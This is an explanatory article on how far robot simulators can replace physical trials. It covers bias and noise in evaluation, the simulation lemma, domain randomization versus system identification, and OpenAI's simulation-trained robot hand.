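# Simulators and the sim-to-real gap: how far simulation can replace slow physical feedback

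## What a simulator replaces and where it departs from reality

A simulator is a computer model that predicts what a physical system will do next, and people use it in place of the system. There are simulators of robot arms, road traffic, fusion plasmas, drug molecules and crystals. They matter to machine learning because a program that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and physical trials are slow. Robots break, fusion laboratories ration their experimental shots, and a chemical measurement can take weeks. A simulated trial requires little besides computing time. But no simulator matches the physical system exactly, and a program trained in simulation learns from the simulator's errors as well as from the physics. How much slow physical feedback a simulator can replace depends on how large those errors are and how much training comes to rely on them.

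### Trial and error on a real robot

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses (camera images, joint angles) into its next action. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, in simulation or on the real arm. In reinforcement learning, a scoring program gives each rollout a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. A policy trained from scratch may need thousands or millions of rollouts before it works well.

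Each trial on a real machine takes real time. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, describes a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, that needed 65 hours to acquire the simple skill of driving around without bumping into things. The method was artificial evolution, which breeds new controllers from the best of a population and, like reinforcement learning, has to test every candidate. Jakobi also notes that something has to carry the robot back to its starting place, that the battery runs down, and that robots tend to break after days of colliding with walls.

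Better algorithms have reduced the robot time needed for training more than the manual work. QT-Opt, a system that learned to grasp objects from camera images, needed months of robot time across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026). Newer methods can train on the robot in minutes, but only when every attempt starts from nearly the same position. According to *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), an attempt takes robot time, causes wear and requires human attention, and a reset, which means putting everything back for another try, can do all three. Researchers can sometimes avoid manual resets. One group trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without them by choosing tasks that undo one another.

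Then somebody has to score the attempt. On hardware, a person often has to watch and write down the result, such as whether the tomato stayed on the plate or rolled off a second later. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) attribute the small samples in robotics, where most studies report a success rate from about 20 to 40 trials, to this manual logging, careful resets and the shortage of robots to run in parallel.

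### What simulation changes about feedback

A simulator avoids most of this. It can run faster than real time and put the tomato back instantly. Liu points out in the course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* that it also has exact values for quantities that are hard to measure on hardware, such as contact forces and an object's position. A program can therefore check whether the tomato is on the plate by reading its position. Simulated crashes also injure no one. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) says that most reinforcement learning stays inside simulators because of the consequences of bad actions and the scarcity of real data.

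*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) gives unusually concrete figures for the time simulation saves. Recording one demonstration by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, took about 48 seconds including resets. Simulation produced 2,000 episodes in about 2.5 hours and required a person for roughly one minute, to film the task and scan the scene. Once the scene was ready, each episode took about 3.6 seconds on one graphics processor, some 13 times faster than teleoperation. Human time per episode fell by a factor of more than 1,000, excluding half an hour of robot setup that both methods needed.

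What comes back, though, is a score in the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, separate two quantities here. The reality gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real system behave: put both in the same state, apply the same action, and compare what happens next and what the sensors report. The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, π. Write J(π) for its expected return, which is the total reward it collects in a rollout, averaged over many rollouts, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Then

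performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

or in words, the absolute difference between the policy's expected returns in the two settings. If the reward is 1 for a tomato on the plate and 0 otherwise, with no discount for lateness, J is just the success rate. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time on the real arm has a performance gap of 10 percentage points.

A less accurate simulator does not always produce a larger performance gap. A policy with a lot of room for error may show almost no gap even in a crude simulator. Jakobi compares this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where the aim can be off by a metre and the shot still hits. By contrast, a task that depends on one delicate contact can show a large gap even in a good simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore treat a perfect copy of reality as both unattainable and unnecessary.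 However, a small performance gap does not show that a policy works, since a policy that fails every time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

### Noise shrinks with more trials and bias does not

Real trials are noisy whereas simulated trials are biased, and this difference determines how far simulated trials can replace real ones.

If a policy's true success rate is 50%, each real trial gives a 1 or a 0, with variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of n independent trials has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. With 25 trials, the expected squared error is 0.01, so the typical error is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Four times as many trials would halve the typical error.

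Suppose the same policy succeeds 60% of the time in a simulator. Simulated runs are noisy too, but an engineer can easily do a million of them, which removes almost all the noise. The estimate is then very close to 60%, which is 10 points off the real rate. Its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, the same as for 25 real trials, so even unlimited runs in this simulator are no more accurate than 25 trials on the real arm. With fewer runs, the simulator is less accurate. 25 simulated runs are as accurate as about 13 real ones, 100 as about 20, and 1,000 as about 24.

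The general rule is

n = variance / bias²

where the variance is that of a single real trial, and n is the number of real trials that the simulator can match when it runs without limit. Because the bias enters as a square, improvements to the simulator pay off quickly. For the same coin-flip policy, a bias of 5 points is worth 100 real trials, a bias of 2 points 625, and a bias of 1 point 2,500. At 20 points the simulator is worth about 6.

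A simulator that is off by 10 points is about as informative as the 20 to 40 hardware trials in a typical robotics study. But the variance of a trial falls as the policy gets better. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and a simulator with a 10-point bias is less informative than 5 real trials. So a simulator with a fixed bias is least useful for evaluation when a policy is nearly good enough to release.

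Measuring a simulator's bias also requires some real trials. Badithela and colleagues run the policy on the real robot in a small number of situations, run the same situations in simulation, and use the average difference to correct a much larger batch of simulated runs. This removes the bias but brings back noise, because the correction rests on only a few real trials. With unlimited simulation, the remaining variance is that of the real-minus-simulated difference, divided by the number of paired trials. The method therefore improves on real trials alone only if that difference varies less than the real results do. When real and simulated scores have the same spread, this requires a correlation between them above one half.

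Their experimental results roughly match the arithmetic. In 60 paired evaluations of a pick-and-place policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For a different policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers restricted that policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. They also tried adding up to 50,000 simulated runs, but the gains from their main method had levelled off by 5,000. Cutting hardware trials by a quarter is useful, but most of the trials still have to be run on the real robot.

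Bias does less harm when the aim is to choose between policies. A simulator that overstates every policy's score by the same 10 points still ranks them correctly, and a common check is the correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of policies. Training is a harder case because it searches for whatever scores highest in the simulator, which favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose a thousand candidate policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer will have a simulated success rate of about 82% on average, but its real success rate will still be 50%. The simulator has no overall bias here, and the overestimate comes from selecting the highest score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well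 in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases, and that such policies can be dangerous to people near the real robot.

### Brooks's warning and Jakobi's noise

As early as 1992, Rodney Brooks of MIT called it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, because real-world dynamics are very hard to simulate and real sensors often measure something other than what they are supposed to.

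In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this worry on the Khepera. They built a simulation from measurements of the robot's sensors and wheels, then evolved small neural-network controllers in it for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. A run of the obstacle task took about 40 minutes on a workstation and would have taken about 11 hours on the robot. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. They compared simulators with no noise, the same noise they had measured on the robot, and double that amount.

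The match was best with the measured amount of noise. For obstacle avoidance it averaged 8, against 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking the averages, in the same order, were 7.8, 5.6 and 5.4. The experimenters scored only five runs per condition, by eye, so the decimals don't mean much. The individual failures are more informative. In the noiseless simulator, one controller learned to circle the arena forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns always vary slightly, and this controller was also blind on one side, so it hit things. Another controller, from the simulator with double noise, relied on the extra noise in its sensor readings to push it forwards. On the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side.

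So a simulator can have too much noise as well as too little, if the noise is always there for controllers to rely on. Two years later, Jakobi addressed this by changing the simulator at random from one trial to the next. A controller can't rely on an arbitrary detail that is different every time, so the controllers that score well consistently will be those that ignore it. On this view, the simulator can be crude as long as it gets a few essentials roughly right and varies the rest. Jakobi evolved a controller for a T-shaped maze, in which the Khepera had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and treated the maze walls as pieces of one endless straight corridor, yet the controller worked robustly in a real maze. However, if the simulator varies too much, training may not produce any controller that copes.

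This only partly refuted Brooks. Jakobi and colleagues conceded that the Khepera, with its extremely accurate motors, was probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and that Brooks had likely based his opinion on rather different machines.

### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues stress that the reality gap is really a large collection of smaller gaps, each from some simplification in the simulator. The main ones are these:

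| Source | What simulators usually assume | What the real system does |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at points and obey a simple friction rule | Surfaces give under pressure, friction changes with speed, and contacts alternate between sticking and slipping |
| Deformation | Parts are rigid and joints ideal | Links bend and vibrate, and joints have play in them |
| Actuators and delay | Motors deliver the commanded force at once | Motors lag, firmware filters the commands, and messages arrive late or get lost |
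| Battery | Full power is always available | Voltage sags under load and with age, and the motors weaken with it |
| Sensors | Readings are ideal, apart from simple random noise | Errors depend on temperature, motion, lighting and surfaces |
| Wear and heat | The robot never changes | Parts loosen and fatigue, and motors behave differently when warm |
| Other people | Humans follow preset patterns of movement | People respond to context, often irrationally |

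When a robot handles objects, errors in simulating contact do the most damage, because a grasp that holds in simulation can fail in reality if the friction model is slightly wrong. People tend to underestimate errors from the motors. Even with a perfect model of the robot's body and perfect sensors, the mismatch between commanded and delivered force can outweigh all other errors, and manufacturers often lock the firmware where it arises. Errors also compound during a rollout, because an early slip puts the robot in a position that training never covered, where the policy's next action is likely to be worse.

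Engineers can make simulators more accurate to an extent, but finer time steps and more realistic contact take more computing time. That slows the simulation down, and speed was the reason for having it. Critics in the 1990s already argued that an accurate simulator of a complicated robot would be so slow to run, and take so much work to build, that it would lose its advantage over the real robot.

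How to fix a simulator's error depends on the kind of error. Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, distinguishes a simulator that has the right equations but wrong numbers, such as an incorrect mass or friction coefficient, from one that leaves out an effect, such as the flexing of a link or the drag of a cable. Measurement can correct wrong numbers, though not always uniquely, because a block that resists a push may be heavy, rough or both, and the recorded motion looks the same. Adjusting the numbers cannot add an effect that the equations leave out. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds a third kind of error, in how success is defined. Exact scoring makes simulation attractive, but the score can measure the wrong thing. For example, a simulator may count a peg as inserted because it has reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

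### Narrowing the gap or living with it

Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and using it on the real system. Engineers call the transfer zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the real system. Four techniques recur in almost every attempt.

System identification means measuring the real system to set the simulator's parameters. For example, an engineer might push a block, record how it moves, and find the mass and friction values that make the simulator reproduce that motion. The measurements have to involve the physical properties the task depends on, since a grasp that never slips provides little information about sliding friction.

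Domain randomization descends from Jakobi's idea. It trains a policy across many simulators with varied parameters, in the hope that a policy that works in all of them will also work on the real system. If the parameter range is too narrow, the real system may fall outside it, and if it is too broad, the policy becomes overcautious or fails to learn.

A residual model learns from real data to correct a simulator's remaining errors, including those caused by effects that the simulator's equations omit. It can be inaccurate in conditions that the data did not cover.

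Real-to-sim-to-real starts from recordings of a real scene, such as a particular kitchen counter. Engineers build a simulation from the recordings, train the policy in it, and then deploy the policy in the real scene.

A more radical option is to learn the whole simulator from recorded data instead of writing it from the equations of physics. A simulator learned this way is called a world model. Which of these options works best depends on the system, and even for a system as simple as a pendulum, choosing between measuring and randomizing requires an experiment.

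All of these methods except plain domain randomization use real data, which the simulator was supposed to save. *Physical AI* lists three uses for that data: training the policy directly, calibrating the simulator, and checking the result. The same recordings can't serve all three purposes. Rollouts used to fit a simulator are no evidence that the fit is accurate, and trials used to pick the best policy can't establish how good it is, so some real trials have to be kept back for the final check.

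## A pendulum experiment: measure the real system or randomize the simulator

An engineer with a few hours on a real robot can use them for system identification, or measure little and rely on domain randomization. The choice matters even when the simulator's errors are small, because each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one and errors can accumulate.

### How small errors grow

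The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of a fixed policy's expected return, or value. Suppose each step gives a reward from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by g^t, where the discount g is slightly below 1. The value then can't exceed 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

Suppose also that the simulator has the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. In each state, the total variation error is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. The one-step error e is the largest such share across all states. If e is 0.01, each simulated step has at most a 1% chance of going to the wrong next state.

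Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof, which compares each step with the next. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's simulated and real values, over all starting states. After one step, the difference has two sources:

- The simulator sends a share e of the probability to wrong states. Being in the wrong state can change the value by at most 1/(1 − g), and this happens one step ahead, so it contributes at most g·e/(1 − g).
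- From the next state onwards, the simulator goes on making errors. These change the value by at most D, again one step ahead, which contributes at most g·D.

Therefore D ≤ g·e/(1 − g) + g·D. Moving g·D to the left and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma:

D ≤ g·e/(1 − g)²

The bound has one factor of 1/(1 − g) because a single wrong step can affect all the later ones, and another because errors can occur at many steps. With g = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can shift the value by up to 9.9 out of 100. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is nearly useless because no value can be off by more than 100.

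This worst-case limit is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr point out that the proof counts some of the same probability of divergence more than once. Their exact limits are about 9.0 for an error of 0.001 and 49.7 for 0.01. A system with two states reaches them. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing. The real policy stays in the good state, but in the simulator it slips into the bad one with probability e per step and never returns. Errors often do less damage in physical systems, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and an arm that ends up a millimetre to the left can move back.

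### Why training seeks out the errors

The lemma covers a policy fixed in advance. A policy chosen for its simulated score can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's score by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's score by the same amount. With an error of 0.001 and the original bound, that shortfall could reach 19.8 points.

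Engineers also rarely know e. The lemma requires the largest error in any state, but comparing the simulator with recorded data gives only the average error over the recorded states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that average accuracy is the wrong target for this reason. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that earns a high reward, which the policy then learns to repeat. Fitting the simulator to an existing policy's rollouts doesn't prevent this because, as *Physical AI* notes, the simulator can still be wrong in states that policy never visits.

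Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an adversary, a policy that searches for the largest difference between simulated and real value. The simulator then improves where the adversary found it. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Errors that don't affect the reward can stay, so a robot's simulator need not predict the static on a television in the background. But finding the harmful errors still requires data from the real system.

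### Ten rollouts of measurement

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measuring with randomizing on a pendulum driven by a motor with limited torque. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real pendulum, which made it practical to repeat the experiment many times. The hidden mass was 2 and the length 1.5, whereas an engineer's initial guess would have been 1 for both.

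They allowed 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 measurement rollouts, in which the motor applied random torques and a noisy sensor recorded the speed. They then searched for the mass and length that best predicted the next speed reading. Around this estimate, they trained policies with five widths of randomization, from none to ±50%. They ran each of the 25 combinations with ten random seeds. The score is a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better.

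| Measurement rollouts | Training range | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Measuring with ten rollouts closed almost the entire gap between the score with no measurement and the best score. With any measurement, randomizing around the estimate lowered the score. The widest band lowered it by 165 to 198 points, and even a 20% band lowered it by 18 to 35.

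Without measurement, randomizing within a band around the initial guess unsurprisingly failed, because the band did not include the true mass. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, from 0.3 to 3 for both parameters, covered the true values but still scored −749, statistically indistinguishable from using the guess alone.

The figure of ten rollouts is specific to this setup. With half the sensor noise, about five were enough, and with double the noise it took closer to fifty. When the initial guess was nearly right, measuring gained only 29 points. When the guess was further off, wide randomization did help if nothing was measured, but measuring helped more.

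Measurement did not need to recover the true parameters. After 50 rollouts, the estimate's error was still more than half that of the initial guess, partly because sensor noise biased the fit. This error did little harm, possibly because a pendulum's response to torque depends on mass and length together, so an error in one can partly offset an error in the other.

### One policy for every pendulum

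The same physics helps explain why it was not enough for the randomized range to include the hidden pendulum. A given torque accelerates a pendulum in inverse proportion to its mass times its length squared. This product is 1 for the initial guess and 4.5 for the hidden pendulum, but across the plausible range it goes from 0.027 to 27, a factor of 1,000. A push that barely moves the heaviest pendulum would throw the lightest one far past the top.

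A policy that sees only the current angle and speed has to respond the same way to the same reading, whichever pendulum it is controlling. Training finds the response with the best average score, which can be mediocre on every individual pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar add that some extreme pendulums are hard to control at all, and that training on the wide range may have needed more than the 75,000 steps they used.

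A policy with memory could do better by working out from the first few swings which pendulum it has. OpenAI relied on such memory when it trained a robot hand with large-scale domain randomization. Rizvi and Tomar do not mention giving their policy any. Memory is essential in the theory presented in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021). The theory concerns how much less reward a policy trained across M simulators earns on the real system than the best possible policy there. In a rollout of H steps, this loss could be as large as H.

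The argument starts with a strategy of trying actions that distinguish the simulators, ruling out those that don't match the results, and then acting optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this strategy loses at most C in every simulator. The policy with the best average score must then lose at most C on average, and so at most M·C in any one of the M simulators, including the one that matches reality. The loss grows only as a power of log H if the simulators are clearly distinguishable, and roughly as √H otherwise, so even then the loss per step shrinks as the rollout gets longer.

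These guarantees hold only if one of the simulators matches reality and the policy can recover from any state it gets into, so it must not break the robot. When there are infinitely many simulators, enough of them must be close to reality, because the bound on the loss is inversely proportional to their share. A high average reward also doesn't ensure safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, but the policy with the best average reward breaks a safety limit on the real system.

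So randomization with memory still involves system identification, but the policy does it during the rollout rather than the engineer beforehand. This approach makes most sense when the system changes from one rollout to the next, for example when a robot picks up objects of unknown weight. If the pendulum stays the same, measuring it once is simpler.

### When no setting of the simulator is right

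Rizvi and Tomar stress that their test favoured measurement, because the simulator could represent the "real" pendulum exactly and only two parameters were unknown. They expect randomization to be more valuable on real robots, where some errors come from effects the simulator leaves out.

Experiments on a real robot arm support this. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) adjusted a simulated arm until it responded to commands like the real one, and made educated guesses for properties such as object friction. A policy trained only at these settings succeeded in every simulated trial of reaching for a point and of pushing a puck to a target, but in only 19% of trials at each task on the real arm. Randomizing up to 67 of the simulator's parameters raised the real-arm success rate to 62% for reaching and 33% for pushing.

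A cruder method, which left the parameters alone and applied random forces to the simulated arm and puck, did at least as well. It succeeded in 86% of reaching trials and 81% of pushing trials. Each figure comes from 21 real trials, so the difference from parameter randomization could be chance for reaching but probably isn't for pushing. Tuning the random forces took a few hours, compared with several days for the parameters, and didn't require knowing what was wrong with the simulator. An unmodelled delay or a sticky patch of table pushes the arm off course, and a policy trained to recover from random pushes may recover from that too. Neither method solved a harder task, sliding a puck across a tilting plate, where random forces succeeded once in seven trials and parameter randomization never did.

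Memory generally made the real results worse. With random forces, policies with memory succeeded in 10% of reaching trials and 38% of pushing trials. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, whose results concern long rollouts in which one simulator is correct. Each attempt lasted 6 to 8 seconds, with ten decisions a second, and Valassakis and colleagues suggest that this was too short to learn much about the system.

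When a simulator is wrong, the settings that best match the real motion may not produce the best policy. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary system identification, which matches the real motion, with a method that chooses simulator settings to improve the resulting policy's score. The method first learned to adjust the settings on many simulated targets, then adjusted them using a few real trials. In one test, on a double pendulum whose parameters lay outside the simulator's range, system identification matched the motion more than twice as closely, but its policy scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.95 for the other method.

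Their test with a real robot and a spatula shows how this can happen. The robot had to scoop up thin slices of imitation cucumber, and the simulator could represent food only as ellipsoids or cylinders. System identification selected a cylinder, which is what a slice looks like, and the resulting policy failed completely. The other method selected an ellipsoid, and its policy succeeded in 60% of trials, though there were only five. Training with the wrong shape led the policy to keep the spatula on the table longer, which worked on the real slices.

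Even with a wrong simulator, system identification did better here than broad randomization. It scored higher than training across the simulator's whole range in all ten simulated tests of pushing and scooping, eight of which had targets outside that range. Valassakis and colleagues got their improvement by adding variation to a simulator they had already partly fitted, not by replacing measurement with variation.

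Policies sometimes work better on a real robot when the simulator leaves out the difficult physics. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer Spot, a four-legged robot, through a furnished lobby. Their detailed simulators modelled the forces on the legs, while a crude one just moved the robot to wherever the policy told it to go. Policies from the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 real trials, while those from two detailed simulators succeeded 40% and about 67% of the time.

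Much of this difference came from speed. In a related comparison on another robot, the crude simulator provided ten times as many training steps in less than half the time. The policies trained in the detailed simulators were also weak before transfer, succeeding 60% and 20% of the time in a simulation of the same lobby. The crude approach worked because Spot comes with a good walking controller, so the policy only had to choose a direction and speed. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, needs detailed physics. They also found that Spot took more efficient routes when they measured the errors between its commanded and actual speeds and added them to the simulation.

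### Measuring first and randomizing what remains

Measuring the real system can improve performance on hardware even when the simulator is imperfect. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) clamped one motor of a small two-legged robot to a table and estimated its friction, damping and inertia from recordings of its movements. They then trained one walking policy with these values and another with the simulator's defaults, using no randomization for either. Over seven seconds, the real robot drifted from its heading by an average of 27 degrees with the fitted values, compared with 109 degrees with the defaults, and walked 1.64 metres instead of 1.12. The defaults were a weak baseline because they set joint friction and damping to zero.

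Measurement and randomization can be combined by using recorded data to set the width of the randomization. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that a range fitted this way shrinks to the true parameters as data accumulate. This agrees with the pendulum result, where the best width after measurement was zero. The same limits also apply, since the simulator must be able to represent the real system and it must be possible to distinguish the parameters from the data. For linear systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that well-chosen randomization eventually performs as well as training at the best estimate. When data are very scarce, designing for the worst plausible system can be safer, because it can keep the system stable with only a rough estimate.

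Recent work combines the two approaches according to what is easy to measure. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) moved the joints of a robot arm and hand back and forth to estimate each joint's stiffness and damping. It then randomized the robot's parameters around their nominal values, and used wider ranges for the objects the robot would handle, because their weight and friction were less well known. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) improves the measurements by designing test motions that separate the effects of different parameters. This addresses cases like the block, which may resist a push because it is heavy or because it is rough.

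Soft robots are harder because engineers can't easily measure their material properties in place. *Vid2Sid* (2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to adjust the simulator from video. *Swim2Real* (2026) applies a similar method to a soft robotic fish and checks each of the model's suggestions against measured marker positions.

*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) combines calibration with a residual model and updates both while the robot runs. Yu and Liu tested this on a wheeled robot with a broken axle, driving over snow, mud and wet grass. When a detector flags unusual motion, a neural network uses the last two seconds of driving to infer a spread of likely values for the simulator's parameters, for the error that remains in the predicted motion, and for errors in the robot's terrain map. The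 policy then trains briefly across simulators drawn from that spread, so the measurements determine the randomization.

On rough ground, a policy that continued training directly on the real data completed 26% of its laps. Calibrating only the simulator's parameters raised this to 52%, and also including the errors that remained after calibration raised it to 70%. With 27 laps per method, the improvement from 52% to 70% could be due to chance. But in separate simulated tests, leaving out these errors lowered the score in all ten combinations of robot and terrain.

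## OpenAI's robot hand, trained only in simulation

In October 2019, OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube with a policy trained entirely in simulation. A year earlier, it had taught the same model of hand to turn a block, also by training only in simulation. But the engineers used the real hand throughout to calibrate the simulator and to find out which policies worked.

### Turning a block

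The tendon-driven Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). It had been on sale since 2005, but few people had adopted it because it was hard to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) placed a block on the hand's palm and gave the policy a target orientation for the block. Once the block was within about 23 degrees of the target, the policy got a new one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

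The simulator was a rough approximation. It applied forces directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated the fingers and block as rigid. The team also chose the policy's sensors based on how well each could be simulated. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside each fingertip, but that pressure also changes with temperature and the weather. The policy therefore relied on cameras that tracked the fingertips and the block instead of using touch.

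The team used domain randomization to compensate for the remaining errors. They varied masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30% between simulated trials, and added delays, play in the motors and small random pushes on the block. The policy trained this way reached a median of 13 targets per trial across ten trials on the real hand, compared with 2 when physical properties were fixed in training and 0 with no randomization at all. However, with randomization, reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3, or 50 hours of computing instead of 1.5.

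Some failures came from things the team had left out. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. With a ball, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row, perhaps because the team had not varied the properties that govern rolling.

### Automatic domain randomization

The block result depended on months of manual tuning, in which engineers adjusted the ranges, trained a policy, tested it on the hand and adjusted them again. This was real feedback too, although it went to the engineers and not to the training algorithm. For the cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let an algorithm choose the ranges. Each simulator parameter, such as the cube's size, has a lower and an upper limit, and the algorithm moves these limits during training:

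1. At the start, both limits of each parameter sit at the same value, based on measurements of the real robot. There is only one simulated environment.
2. In half of the runs, the algorithm picks one parameter and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws all the others at random from their current ranges, runs the policy and records how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once it has 240 results for the same limit, it averages them. If the average is 20 targets or more, the limit moves outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, the limit moves inwards. Anything in between leaves it where it is.
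4. In the other half of the runs, the algorithm draws every parameter from its current range. Both kinds of run provide training data for the policy.

By the end of training, the simulated cube could be 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide and weigh 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

Starting with narrow ranges makes the task easier to learn. In a simulated comparison on the block, the policy whose ranges grew during training learned faster than those trained on fixed ranges, and wider fixed ranges made learning slower.

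The algorithm uses no real data after its first step. It makes each range as wide as the policy can handle, whereas methods that fit a range to recorded data make it as wide as the engineers' uncertainty. The simulated values of gravity included 14 m/s², for example, although nobody doubted the real value in the laboratory. Akkaya and colleagues wanted such variety because they thought it might force the policy to learn how to adapt.

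### How memory helps on the real hand

The policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of internal numbers from each step to the next as its memory. These numbers change during a trial, while the network's learned weights stay fixed.

If the fingers in one simulated trial respond more slowly than expected, they won't move as far after a command. A policy that retains this information can send a stronger command next time. The simulator's parameters mostly stay the same within a trial, so information from the first few seconds remains useful. Akkaya and colleagues argue that with enough variety, the network can't store a separate solution for every environment, so training favours a general procedure for working out which one it is in. That procedure could then also work on the real hand, which is another unfamiliar environment.

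The researchers tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of turning the whole cube over. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. Erasing the policy's memory partway through slowed the next flip, though not to the first flip's time, because the cube was already in a good position. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then became less frequent as the trial went on. A separate small network, given only the policy's memory, predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy after a few seconds. It did little better than chance on the cube's mass, which probably matters less for turning a face.

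There is less evidence from the real hand. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' block experiments, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, while two versions without memory reached medians of 3 and 3.5, with ten trials for each policy. Memory generally hurt in the short attempts on Valassakis and colleagues' robot arm, but the hand had far more time to benefit from it. The hand's memory took about 5 seconds to reflect the block's size, and a trial with the block or cube can last minutes.

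### Thirteen thousand years of practice

Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as the block policy had needed in 2018. The team kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network during that period, so a single run without those changes might have needed less. OpenAI had one hand, which kept breaking, and would have needed roughly 13,000 running nonstop to collect as much experience on hardware in a year.

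### Simulated and real scores

Before moving on to the cube, the team compared policies on the block. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot, with at most 50 targets per trial.

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as measured in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| The same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
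| Manual ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, under 1 day | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longer run | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic ranges, largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the two 14-day policies, which had the same network, settings and computing power. The manual one did slightly better in simulation, but the automatic one reached about five times as many targets on the robot.

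Across the seven policies tested in 2019, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and the best and worst policies were the same in both. But the simulated scores were a very poor guide to how well a policy would work on the real hand. Four policies scored between 40.5 and 46.7 in simulation, while their real averages ranged from 2.7 to 32.0. One reason is that the simulated test was too easy, since six of the seven policies had a median of 50, the maximum. Another is that the simulated trials used the manual ranges from 2018, so the manual policy was tested on conditions drawn from its own training.

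The performance gap between simulation and the robot would also have been misleading. It was 39.8 targets for the manual policy and 19.6 for the automatic policy with less than a day of training, but that automatic policy performed worst of all on the robot.

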